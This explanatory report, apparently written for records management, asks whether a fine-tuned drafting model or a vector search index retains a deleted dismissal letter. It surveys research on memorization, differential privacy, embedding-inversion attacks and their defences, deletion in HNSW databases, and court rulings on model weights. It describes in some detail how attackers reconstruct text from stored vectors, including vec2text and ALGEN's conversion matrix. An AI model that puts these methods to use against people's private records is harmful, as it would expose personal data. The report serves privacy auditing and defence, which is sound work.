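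Storage capacity helps explain why a model can hold one whole novel but only traces of most others. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by how much the model helps compress a text. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. Suppose a reference model that was not trained on a 50-token passage gives each correct token a probability of 0.05. The passage then takes 216 bits to encode. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the passage takes only 8 bits. The 208-bit difference is the information the trained model holds about this passage beyond general patterns of the language.

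To find the most a model can memorize, researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no grammar or facts to learn, so anything a model retains about them is memorization. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

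At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes at four characters per token, or some 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at only about 7 terabytes, but even that is nearly 2,000 times the capacity. Spread evenly, the capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token. Text cannot be compressed that far, so the model cannot be a complete copy of its training set.

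The model does not have to spread its capacity evenly, however. At the 4.3 bits per token that the reference model needed in the example, the 500-token dismissal letter takes about 2,200 bits. The model would have room for some 13 million such letters if it stored nothing else, but it also has to store grammar, facts and everything else it uses. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to learn general patterns in place of individual examples. Even so, we cannot conclude from the total capacity that any particular letter is missing.

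The 3.6-bit figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, with the lower end based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits, using the same general method with random labels. At any of these values, a model could not store its whole pretraining set but could store a great many individual documents.

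For fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2.00 bits per weight, as a lower bound, for an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights. If the company's adapter has 20 million weights, it can hold 40 million bits. A fine-tuning set of ten million tokens, the size assumed earlier for one department's files, would take about 43 million bits. The adapter would have room for nearly all of it, so a lack of space would no longer prevent it from storing the letter. Ordinary training may store far less than the adapter can hold, since the experiment ran for up to 16,000 steps, and several of its smaller models did not fully learn a single sequence from the largest datasets.

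### Names and numbers in fine-tuned models

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how often a private detail has to appear in fine-tuning data before a model reproduces it. They fine-tuned adapters for four models of one to two billion weights on a mixture of tasks. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the words that preceded each detail and checked whether the output contained it.

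The models hardly ever reproduced details that occurred only once. At ten copies, Llama 3.2 1B produced 64 per cent of them and Google's Gemma 2 2B produced 88 per cent. The newer Gemma 3 1B produced almost none at ten copies but 62 per cent at fifty. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at each level of repetition. The share recovered rose from zero at one copy to 36 per cent at five, 90 per cent at ten and 98 per cent at fifty. One of the training tasks was to list the personal details in a text, which probably made these models more likely to produce them than a model trained for drafting would be.

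Repetition mattered much less in a study of real hospital files. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge reports. Patients' names appeared in the reports but not in the plans the models learned to write. With Llama 3.2 1B, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Personal details in the document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

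The hospital study also shows that a company that tested only its fine-tuned model, without comparing it with the original, would badly overestimate how much the model had memorized. The study's loosest count supplied the first letter of a name and accepted a match with any name in the files. On that count, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B scored 11,754 matches, while the original model, which had never trained on these private reports, scored 9,638. Many of the fine-tuned model's matches are therefore probably good guesses at German names.

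Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the private details, whereas the hospital models only processed them as part of their input. The company's drafting model is closer to the first case because its training text includes the letters themselves, with the names and reasons in them. Counting copies of a letter could understate how often an employee's details are repeated. The letter may occur once in the fine-tuning set, but the employee's name and staff number probably also appear in his warnings, the minutes of his hearing and his appeal. Removing duplicate documents would leave all of those in place.

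Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorized in pretraining. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that three large models, once fine-tuned, reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper disputes that figure because it counts matches as short as five words, pools them over a hundred outputs for each excerpt and lacks a control. The prompts may also have revealed some of the wording. These serious objections make the headline percentage unreliable. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and regards the general effect as well established. An odd sentence from the company's model might therefore come from the supplier's training data rather than the company's own files.

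### What makes memorization more likely

Larger models generally memorize more. Carlini and colleagues found this in versions of GPT-2, and Llama 3.1 8B retained much less of the tested books than Llama 3.1 70B. The pattern does not hold for every document. At the strictest threshold, slightly more of *Sandman Slim* could be extracted from Pythia 12B than from Llama 3.1 70B. In the hospital study, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names that models with 8 to 12 billion weights produced.

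How much text a model memorizes also depends on the developer's training choices. In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues found that models of similar size from different developers memorized very different amounts of the same book, even when all of them had very probably trained on it. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. A records officer therefore cannot infer the risk from a model's size or from a test of an earlier version.

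The text recovered from GPT-2 included long random identifiers. These follow no pattern that a model could learn from other documents, so training can lower the loss on them only by encoding the strings themselves. A model can learn to predict "Yours sincerely" from any other letter, so training on the dismissal letter barely changes how it predicts that phrase. A staff number or a rare surname is hard to predict, so it produces a large loss and therefore a larger correction to the weights. In the experiments with email addresses and phone numbers, a small model seldom reproduced a detail that had appeared once in its training data, but often reproduced one that had appeared five or ten times.

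### What a failed extraction shows

A long match with proper controls is strong evidence that a model has memorized a text, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it has not, because the result depends on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tested the same Llama 3.1 70B weights with prompts of different lengths. The passages they could extract covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

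Refusals are even weaker evidence that text is missing from a model's weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues warn that this does not show the rest was missing from its weights, and their further tests extracted memorized text that the first ones had missed. If the company's model declines to discuss former employees, its weights may still contain information about them.

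If 300 runs from the same opening fail to produce a passage, the company can use the formula for repeated runs to be about 95 per cent confident that q is below 1 per cent. But a q of 0.1 per cent would still give an even chance of disclosure after 693 runs, which a busy office might make in a week. Reliably estimating such a small probability by sampling takes around 100,000 runs, according to Cooper and colleagues' 2026 paper on near-verbatim extraction. Calculating q directly takes less computing and is more precise, though each calculation covers only one opening and one exact wording.

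Indirect tests do not solve this problem. Noor and colleagues also used membership inference, which estimates whether an item was in the training data. They found that one such score was barely better than chance at predicting which details the model would reproduce. The company can record which tests it ran on the letter and the results, but it cannot certify from them that the model holds nothing of the letter.

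### Differential privacy as a limit on memorization

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit where testing cannot. It compares a model trained on a dataset that includes the letter with one trained on the same data without it. For every possible result, such as a model that reproduces the employee's staff number, the training method must satisfy

P(result with the letter) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the letter) + δ

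ε limits how much difference the letter may make, with lower values giving much stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a result would have a one-in-a-million chance without the letter. Leaving δ aside, including the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million if ε is 2, about 148 in a million if ε is 5, and nearly 3,000 in a million if ε is 8. δ is added to each of these limits.

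The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's correction before averaging the batch, so that no single example can move the weights far, and also adds random noise. Noor and colleagues tried the size limit without the noise and got uneven results. Llama 3.2 1B produced almost none of the planted details at ten copies, but all of them at fifty. With noise added and ε set to 5, none of the four models produced any planted details in 9,600 attempts. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might still succeed.

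The guarantee covers only the unit that the developer chose. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-weight Google model pretrained with differential privacy on 13 trillion tokens. Its ε of 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard rule for repeated items, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies bring it to 14 and the multiplier to about 1.2 million, which is too weak to guarantee much. The clean result at fifty copies is encouraging, but the formal guarantee does not explain it, for the same reason. To protect the dismissed employee properly, the company would have to treat everything about him as one unit.

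In a test on about a million training samples, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorization in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, but found some in all the Gemma models trained without it. This protection does not extend to data that a company later uses to fine-tune the model. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma by the ordinary method, it reproduced 46 per cent of the details that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

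Differential privacy also makes models less capable. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On a set of trivia questions it scored 11 per cent, against 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. On one task in the fine-tuning experiments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, private training cut Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 79 to 47 per cent and Gemma 2 2B's from 87 to 74 per cent. Guessing gets about a third right. In the hospital study, private training reduced the loosest count of names by more than 60 per cent, the best result of any method there, but Szep and colleagues found it unstable and slow to tune.

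Differentially private training may also lead a model to fill gaps in what it has learned with falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it made. For articles about AI, the source supported 37.7 per cent of the claims after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent after private training with ε at 16, and 31.6 per cent with ε at 8. Facts had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned them. A drafting model trained this way might not retain why the night supervisor was dismissed but could still generate a believable false reason.

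This trade may still suit a company that wants only the tone of its old letters. The tone recurs in thousands of letters, so a privately trained model has a fair chance of learning it, while a reason for dismissal that appears in one letter should have little effect on the model. The company has to choose private training before it trains on the letters, because a later round of private training does not erase what the model has already memorized.

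## How much text can be recovered from a vector index, and what does deleting an entry remove?

The search index is usually an easier source for the dismissal letter than a model's weights, because many indexes store the text chunks beside the vectors. Anyone who copies such an index can read why the night supervisor lost his job. The search application may show personnel files only to certain managers, but that restriction does not apply to a copy of the index. Whether anyone can recover the letter from the weights depends on how the company trained the model and how often the letter's contents appeared in the training data.

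Vectors are sometimes stored without the text they were made from. A company may send only the vectors to a hosted database and keep the text on its own servers, or its index may hold links instead of text. An incomplete deletion can also remove the text and leave the vector. In these cases, the text is still at risk if embedding inversion can reconstruct it from the vector.

### Room for a whole passage

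A vector can have enough space to hold a complete passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model represents each passage as a vector of 1,536 numbers, which takes 6,144 bytes at 32 bits per number. A 100-token passage takes about 400 bytes as plain text, so its vector is about 15 times as large. The vector has 491 bits for each token, compared with the 0.002 bits per token of training text that a large model's weights could hold.

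The extra space does not guarantee that anyone can recover the passage. Passages with similar meanings have similar vectors, so "eleven days of absence" and "twelve days of absence" may have almost the same vector, and an inversion program would have to detect the tiny difference. The vector is also the same size for every passage, so a long passage gets fewer bits per token than a short one.

### Guessing the text and correcting the guess

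The best-known inversion method, vec2text, dates from 2023. It uses two language models of about 220 million weights each, an inverter and a corrector. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe how it works:

1. The inverter turns the target vector into a first guess at the text.
2. The program embeds this guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
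3. It subtracts the guess's vector from the target vector.
4. The corrector receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop getting closer or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the target is the chunk with the reasons for dismissal, whose vector was (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-number example. The guesses and their vectors here are invented.

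| Guess | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| The manager discussed attendance | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| The supervisor missed several shifts | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| The night supervisor was absent for eleven days | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.998 |

If the target had only two numbers, many sentences would fit it equally well. Far fewer fit a target with hundreds of numbers, so a close match to one is good evidence that the guess is nearly right.

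Repeated corrections greatly increase the share of passages recovered exactly. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the original vec2text models on 1,000 passages of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. The passages came from the same dataset as the models' training text, and their vectors came from GTR-base, an open embedding model. None of the first guesses was exactly right, but 59 per cent were after 50 rounds of correction. When the program also kept several candidate texts in each round, it recovered 94 per cent of the passages exactly, compared with 92 per cent in the 2023 study.

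### Commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes tested whether the method also works on newer commercial models. They trained inverters and correctors on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tried to recover 800 texts of each of five types. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence. The program could correct its guess up to five times and kept one candidate at a time. The table shows the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

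| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and many probably followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not test the program without the vectors, so they could not tell how much of its output came from the vectors and how much from guessing likely sentences. But guesswork alone probably could not produce nearly half of 800 particular sentences. They trained each model only once, so the small differences in the table are unreliable. They also did not measure how often the program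 recovered names or numbers.

### Longer passages and unfamiliar subjects

The dismissal letter is harder to recover than a single sentence because its 500 tokens make three chunks of about 167 tokens each, longer than any passage in these tests. When Seputis and colleagues tried passages of about 81 tokens with an older OpenAI model, ada-002, the program recovered only 8 per cent exactly. It still got most of the words right, averaging 84 out of 100 for word overlap.

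They also tested the method on collections outside its training data, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Questions averaging 16 tokens scored 95, but news articles cut to 128 tokens scored 8. Length seems to explain much of this drop. One unfamiliar collection, at about 73 tokens, scored 55, close to the 58 for the training collection. Subject and style matter too, since a collection averaging 24 tokens scored only 58. Several of these scores were well below those in the 2023 study, possibly because the original researchers used other versions of the model.

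An attacker may not need the exact wording. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried to recover Wikipedia passages of up to 512 characters with a ready-made vec2text model. The recovered texts averaged 20.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Part of that score is coincidence, because any two pieces of fluent English share some words. When the researchers added so much noise to the vectors that nothing of the original could remain, the model still scored about 7.3.

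These rough reconstructions still contained personal details. The program recovered 25.5 per cent of the names and 46.4 per cent of the places from the vectors of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered 49.9 per cent of surnames from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. In a control with 200 random vectors, it never produced a correct surname. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers retrained it on medical text, and their best score after retraining covers only a selected set of notes.

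These results suggest that an attacker would have a fair chance of learning the dismissal letter's general subject and perhaps the employee's name, but a poor chance of getting his staff number. The number would be at greater risk if it had its own entry in the index. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36 per cent of easy passwords and 4 per cent of hard ones from vectors that each represented a single password.

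### How much access an attacker needs

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports that training vec2text for a new embedding model originally took 5 million passages with their vectors and two days on four graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five processors for the OpenAI model. A determined attacker could do that, but newer methods need much less.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, trained one text generator on public text, using an embedding model of their own. To apply it to somebody else's vectors, they needed a few leaked passages with the vectors that belonged to them. They embedded the same passages with their own model and calculated a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors, E_V, into their own, E_A:

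W = E_V⁺ E_A

Here E_V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E_V, which gives the best-fitting matrix W in one calculation. Multiplying any other stolen vector by W converts it into a form the generator can turn into text.

With one leaked pair, the method scored about 10 on ROUGE-L, against 7 for random vectors, so a single pair reveals very little. The score passed 20 with 30 pairs and reached 38 to 46 with 1,000, depending on the embedding model. Vec2text stayed below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. The generator scored only 54 on its own model's vectors, so a better generator might recover more.

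An index that stores text would already contain these pairs. If an attacker copied the company's index after the letter's text was deleted but while its vectors remained, a thousand other entries, each with its text and vector, would be enough to calculate W. The attacker could then apply W to the letter's vectors.

Other methods need no leaked pairs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* presents ZSinvert, which uses a language model to propose texts and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a later method, Zero2Text, which also proposes sentences and calculates a conversion matrix as it goes. With either method, an attacker has to send the guesses to the embedding model, which is easy if the company uses a commercial service open to anyone.

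The attacker also has to know which embedding model to query. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider could pick it from a list of candidates by comparing the documents a search system returned, without seeing any vectors. They assumed that the outsider has the same documents, which is unlikely with personnel files. However, an employee or contractor who can copy the index will often know the model already.

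### Noise, compression and encryption

The usual defence adds a small random amount to every number in a vector. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and 768 numbers, the noise moves a vector of length one by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. This has little effect on searches but disrupts vec2text, especially if the attacker can obtain only noisy vectors for the guesses too. Each comparison then includes noise from both vectors, and the error grows to about √2 × 0.28, or 0.39.

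Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, overcame much of this protection. They trained a program to estimate and remove the noise without giving it any clean vectors, then passed the denoised vectors to vec2text. On passages of up to 32 tokens, vec2text had a BLEU score of 63 without noise and 19 with noise, even after training on noisy vectors. Removing the noise first raised the score to 49. ZSinvert scored only about 1 in the same test, although the texts it produced had vectors fairly close to the targets.

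Stronger noise gives better protection but makes searches less accurate. In tests by Chakraborttii and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.048 cut the ROUGE-L score to 8.3, close to the level expected by chance. With that much noise, searches found only 56 per cent of the top ten results they should have found.

Compression gives less consistent results. Many databases store each number in 8 bits instead of 32 to save space. Seputis and colleagues found that this cut the BLEU score from 59 to 19 on one collection without making searches worse, but only from 36 to 27 on another. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that 8-bit vectors kept 93 per cent of the original ROUGE-L score. The inverter Seputis and colleagues used had not been trained on compressed vectors, and the results with noise suggest that an attacker who adapted the method would do better.

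Another defence applies a secret rotation to every vector, which leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, so searches still work. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that Vec2text scored no better than coincidence on rotated vectors until they reversed the rotation with the secret matrix, which a search server normally has to keep available. ALGEN might not need the secret matrix, because its own matrix W can absorb a rotation if the attacker has enough pairs. Chen and colleagues tested several defences, including a secret linear transformation, and found none of them effective against their method. A secret scaling factor is weaker than a rotation because an attacker can cancel it by rescaling every vector to length one, as Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*.

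Feng and colleagues propose having a language model write several questions that the document could answer, then storing the vectors of those questions in the index instead of the document's own vector. In their tests, searches remained about as good as before, but an attacker still recovered about 27 per cent of the document's words on average, or 34 per cent when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The method would offer the dismissed employee limited protection, because a question such as "Why was the night supervisor dismissed for absence?" reveals the most sensitive fact in the letter.

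Some combinations of defenses may work better. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion failed on vectors that combined pooling, a kind of averaging, with added noise. But the experiment used text being sent to a language model and did not test a searchable index.

Encryption protects a stolen disk or backup if the thief does not have the key. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so encryption does not protect them from someone who controls the running server. Mu and colleagues list homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, among the possible defences for retrieval systems. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same kind of access controls and retention periods as their source text, which is the safest policy for most companies.

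### What a delete command does

Many vector databases organise their entries with HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A sparse upper layer contains a few long-distance links, and the bottom layer contains every vector. A search starts at the top and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question's vector, so it does not have to compare the question with every entry.

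This structure makes deletion awkward, because removing a vector breaks the paths that run through it. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, distinguish three methods:

- Logical deletion marks an entry as deleted and leaves it in the graph. Searches can still pass through it but no longer return it.
- Physical deletion removes the entry and its links.
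- Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining entries.

Logical deletion was the fastest method in the researchers' tests, but searches became less accurate as marked entries built up. Rebuilding gave the best search results but took the most computing. In one test on 500,000 vectors, the researchers replaced 100,000 at a time, with a target of finding the nearest entry in at least 84 per cent of searches. With logical deletion, the database needed rebuilding after only one round. Operators therefore have a technical reason to remove marked entries eventually, but no technical reason to do so by the date on a retention schedule.

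Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 with its standard command. After this logical deletion, the database no longer returned those entries, but its files stayed the same size, and the researchers read all 500 vectors straight from the disk. A common HNSW index in FAISS, a vector search library, has no delete function, so an operator has to hide unwanted entries or rebuild the index without them.

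The text stored with a vector can also survive deletion. ChromaDB keeps its list of entries in SQLite, a small general-purpose database. Chakraborttii and colleagues note, in discussing encryption keys, that an ordinary SQLite deletion frees the space without wiping it. Any chunk text that a system keeps in SQLite could therefore remain readable until new data overwrites it.

### When the marked data disappears

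Some HNSW software keeps a deleted vector until a new entry replaces it. *Curator* (2024) explains that the software can then overwrite the old data and repair the nearby links. According to *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), new entries do not automatically reuse old slots. An operator can add them to the end of the index instead, leaving deleted entries in place. Under either setting, a slowly growing personnel archive might keep a deleted vector for years.

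Other systems clean up in batches. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) describes an index that removes deleted entries and reconnects their neighbours once deletions amount to 1 to 10 per cent of its size. In an index of 100,000 chunks, that is 1,000 to 10,000 deletions, so deleting the dismissal letter's three chunks would not trigger a clean-up on its own. Immediate removal is possible, but *MERIT* (2026) explains that repairing the graph after every deletion requires extra searches and slows the system down.

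Some databases clean up on a timer. Weaviate marks deleted objects with records called tombstones and clears them at an interval that the operator can set. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after a deletion, and inferred that the vectors were still there. They could not read the files to confirm this, and may have measured them before a clean-up. File size is also a poor guide to whether a clean-up has happened. In a forum thread, *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user posted a log showing that Weaviate had finished clearing 162,375 tombstones, but disk usage had not fallen.

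An ordinary search cannot show whether deleted data is gone. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 deletion trials across five vector database systems, and none returned a deleted entry among its top 40 results. One of the five was ChromaDB, which can pass this test while the deleted vector is still on its disk.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also claim that a deleted record continues to influence searches, but their evidence is weak. They compared the top five results before and after deleting the best match and found that the average position of the results had moved. This shift was inevitable because a different entry had taken the deleted one's place. Their control deleted a record outside the top five, which would not change the results in the same way. They report that the effect persisted even after a full rebuild, as one would expect if it came only from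 the record's absence.

### Replicas, snapshots and backups

Large services keep several copies of an index, called replicas, so that searches continue if one machine fails. Pinecone, which runs a hosted vector database, says its caches, routers and replicas do not all update at the same time. It removes out-of-date files from each section of the database every four hours and runs a broader clean-up once a week. A company using Pinecone cannot inspect its disks, so it would have to allow for these intervals and get Pinecone to confirm the deletion.

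Rebuilding can create copies. Oracle's database rebuilds an HNSW index automatically after enough changes and writes a full snapshot of the new graph to disk each time. A snapshot written before the letter was deleted would still contain the letter's vectors. The operator needs to find out how long the database keeps old snapshots and whether its backup system copies them elsewhere.

Rebuilding an index does not change earlier copies of it. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered text from an old copy as well as they had before the rebuild. Removing one letter from every backup is often impractical, so many companies wait for backups to expire and replace them in rotation. In case it restores a backup before then, a company needs to keep a list of deleted document identifiers outside the backups and require staff to apply it before anyone uses the restored index.

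Destroying an encryption key can make many encrypted copies unreadable at once. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted deleted vectors and discarded the key, after which their inversion program recovered nothing. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. They acknowledge that a copy made before encryption remains readable. To cover its backups, the company would have to encrypt each document's text and vectors from the start under a separate key, and keep the keys out of those backups. It would also have to erase the key properly, which an ordinary deletion in SQLite does not ensure.

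### Deleting the letter's index entries

When the letter reaches its destruction date, the records officer can follow its three entries through each stage. She should do this before shredding the paper and deleting the scan, because some checks require the letter's text.

| Stage | What may remain afterwards | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entries by document identifier | Vectors and possibly text in the database files | Look up the identifier, then search for sentences from the letter |
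| Run the clean-up | Freed disk space that nothing has overwritten | Find a log entry showing that a clean-up finished after the deletion, then look for the old vectors in the files |
| Rebuild, if the software cannot remove entries | The old index files and earlier snapshots | Compare the number of vectors in the new files with the number of live entries, and confirm that the old files have gone |
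| Update the replicas | Entries on a machine that was offline or slow | Run the same searches on each replica, or get the provider's written confirmation |
| Let the backups expire | The whole letter, until the last old backup goes | List every backup from before the clean-up with its expiry date, and restore one on an isolated machine to test the deletion list |

To look for the old vectors, the records officer needs new ones to compare them with. She can make these by embedding the letter's chunks again, if the company still has the same embedding model and splits the letter in the same places. She should delete the new vectors after the search, because they are another copy. The company can keep the identifier, dates and test results as proof of deletion without keeping any of the letter.

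### Copies that the identifier does not cover

Deleting by identifier removes only entries that carry that identifier. If the indexing software also read a manager's mailbox, a copy of an employee's dismissal letter attached to an old email probably has a different identifier and its own set of chunks. The text of a second scan may differ by a few characters, so a search for exact duplicates would miss it. A vector search with each of the letter's chunks should find near-copies because their vectors are close together. It will also find other employees' dismissal letters, so someone has to read the results.

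Some systems write new text from their source documents and index that as well. They may store a summary of each personnel file or, as Mu and colleagues describe, build a graph of people and the facts that connect them. Deleting the letter's chunks would not remove a line in a summary saying that the night supervisor was dismissed for absence. If the summary covers the whole personnel file, the company has to regenerate it from the remaining documents. The questions in Feng and colleagues' defence pose the same problem, so the company would have to delete the questions' vectors along with the letter.

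Caches are easy to miss because engineers think of them as temporary. A search system may save its answer to a manager's question and reuse it when somebody asks something similar. The saved answer might give the reason for dismissal without citing the letter, and the system could keep returning it after the letter's entries have been deleted. The simplest remedy is to empty the whole cache after a deletion, since the system can rebuild it from the remaining documents. But if the company needs to keep its search logs, it has to search them for the employee's name, his staff number and phrases from the letter.

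## How have courts and data-protection authorities classified weights and embeddings?

Copyright courts have had to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work, and data-protection authorities have had to decide whether it contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most of their answers depend on whether someone can extract the particular text or information from the model, so the same weights may be a copy of one document but not of another.

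### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. GEMA had typed simple requests into ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and received the lyrics exactly or with small changes. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

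The Munich Regional Court compared ChatGPT's outputs with the lyrics and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. It inferred that the model's parameters (its weights) must contain the lyrics in reproducible form. EU copyright law covers reproduction "in any form", even if people can perceive the work only with technical help. ChatGPT's interface provided that help (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

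OpenAI replied that its models hold only patterns learned from the whole training set and string together likely words, so the same request can produce different answers. The judges thought this made no difference because the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the model. In Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, they said it "can remain open how memorization works in detail".

The court did distinguish memorizing from learning, however. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works for automated analysis. The court accepted that developers can rely on this exception when they assemble training data, and that they may convert information about syntax or common terms into parameters. But it held that memorizing a whole lyric goes beyond analysis. On this reasoning, the company's drafting model would be a copy of the dismissal letter if a manager could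 get the letter's text with a simple prompt, but not merely because training on the letter shifted the model's weights.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court, in its ruling, mislabelled memorization as reproduction, and *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that it treated statistical representations as fixed copies. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction. The point about perception is weak, because nobody can read a compressed file either until a program decodes it. Probability is a better objection, because a compressed file decodes to the same text every time, whereas a model may produce a passage on one run and something else on the next.

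The same Munich chamber dealt with that objection on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose software generates songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs and left the melody to the software, which produced recognisable versions of the originals. GEMA had to repeat each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that a reproduction needs a stable storage state that someone can locate and read repeatedly, and that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data.

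The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned six songs, not the whole training set. It compared the model to a JPEG file, which stores an image's information in scattered form, and to an MP3 file, which drops detail that listeners would not notice. It said that anyone with full access to the parameters could meet Suno's storage condition, and that the law does not require the same output every time. It also relaxed its standard from the OpenAI case, where it had described the lyrics as taken over completely. Now it was enough that the parameters had taken over part of a work's content.

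One match in 176 attempts suggests a probability of roughly 0.6 per cent per attempt, which is above the 0.1 per cent threshold that Cooper and colleagues used to classify passages of books as extractable. If the Munich approach stands, a company could not defend its model by showing that it rarely outputs a memorized letter.

A court of first instance issued both judgments. OpenAI has decided to appeal, and Suno can too. OpenAI's appeal is expected to centre on whether memorization is reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

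### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about a different kind of model. Getty Images, which owns a large photographic archive, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that Getty withdrew its main copyright claim before the end of the trial. It had trouble proving that the model was trained in the United Kingdom or that the weights had copied its pictures. It kept a secondary claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

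The judge, Mrs Justice Smith, agreed with Getty that an imported "article" can be intangible, so a model can qualify. But she held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of Getty's works.

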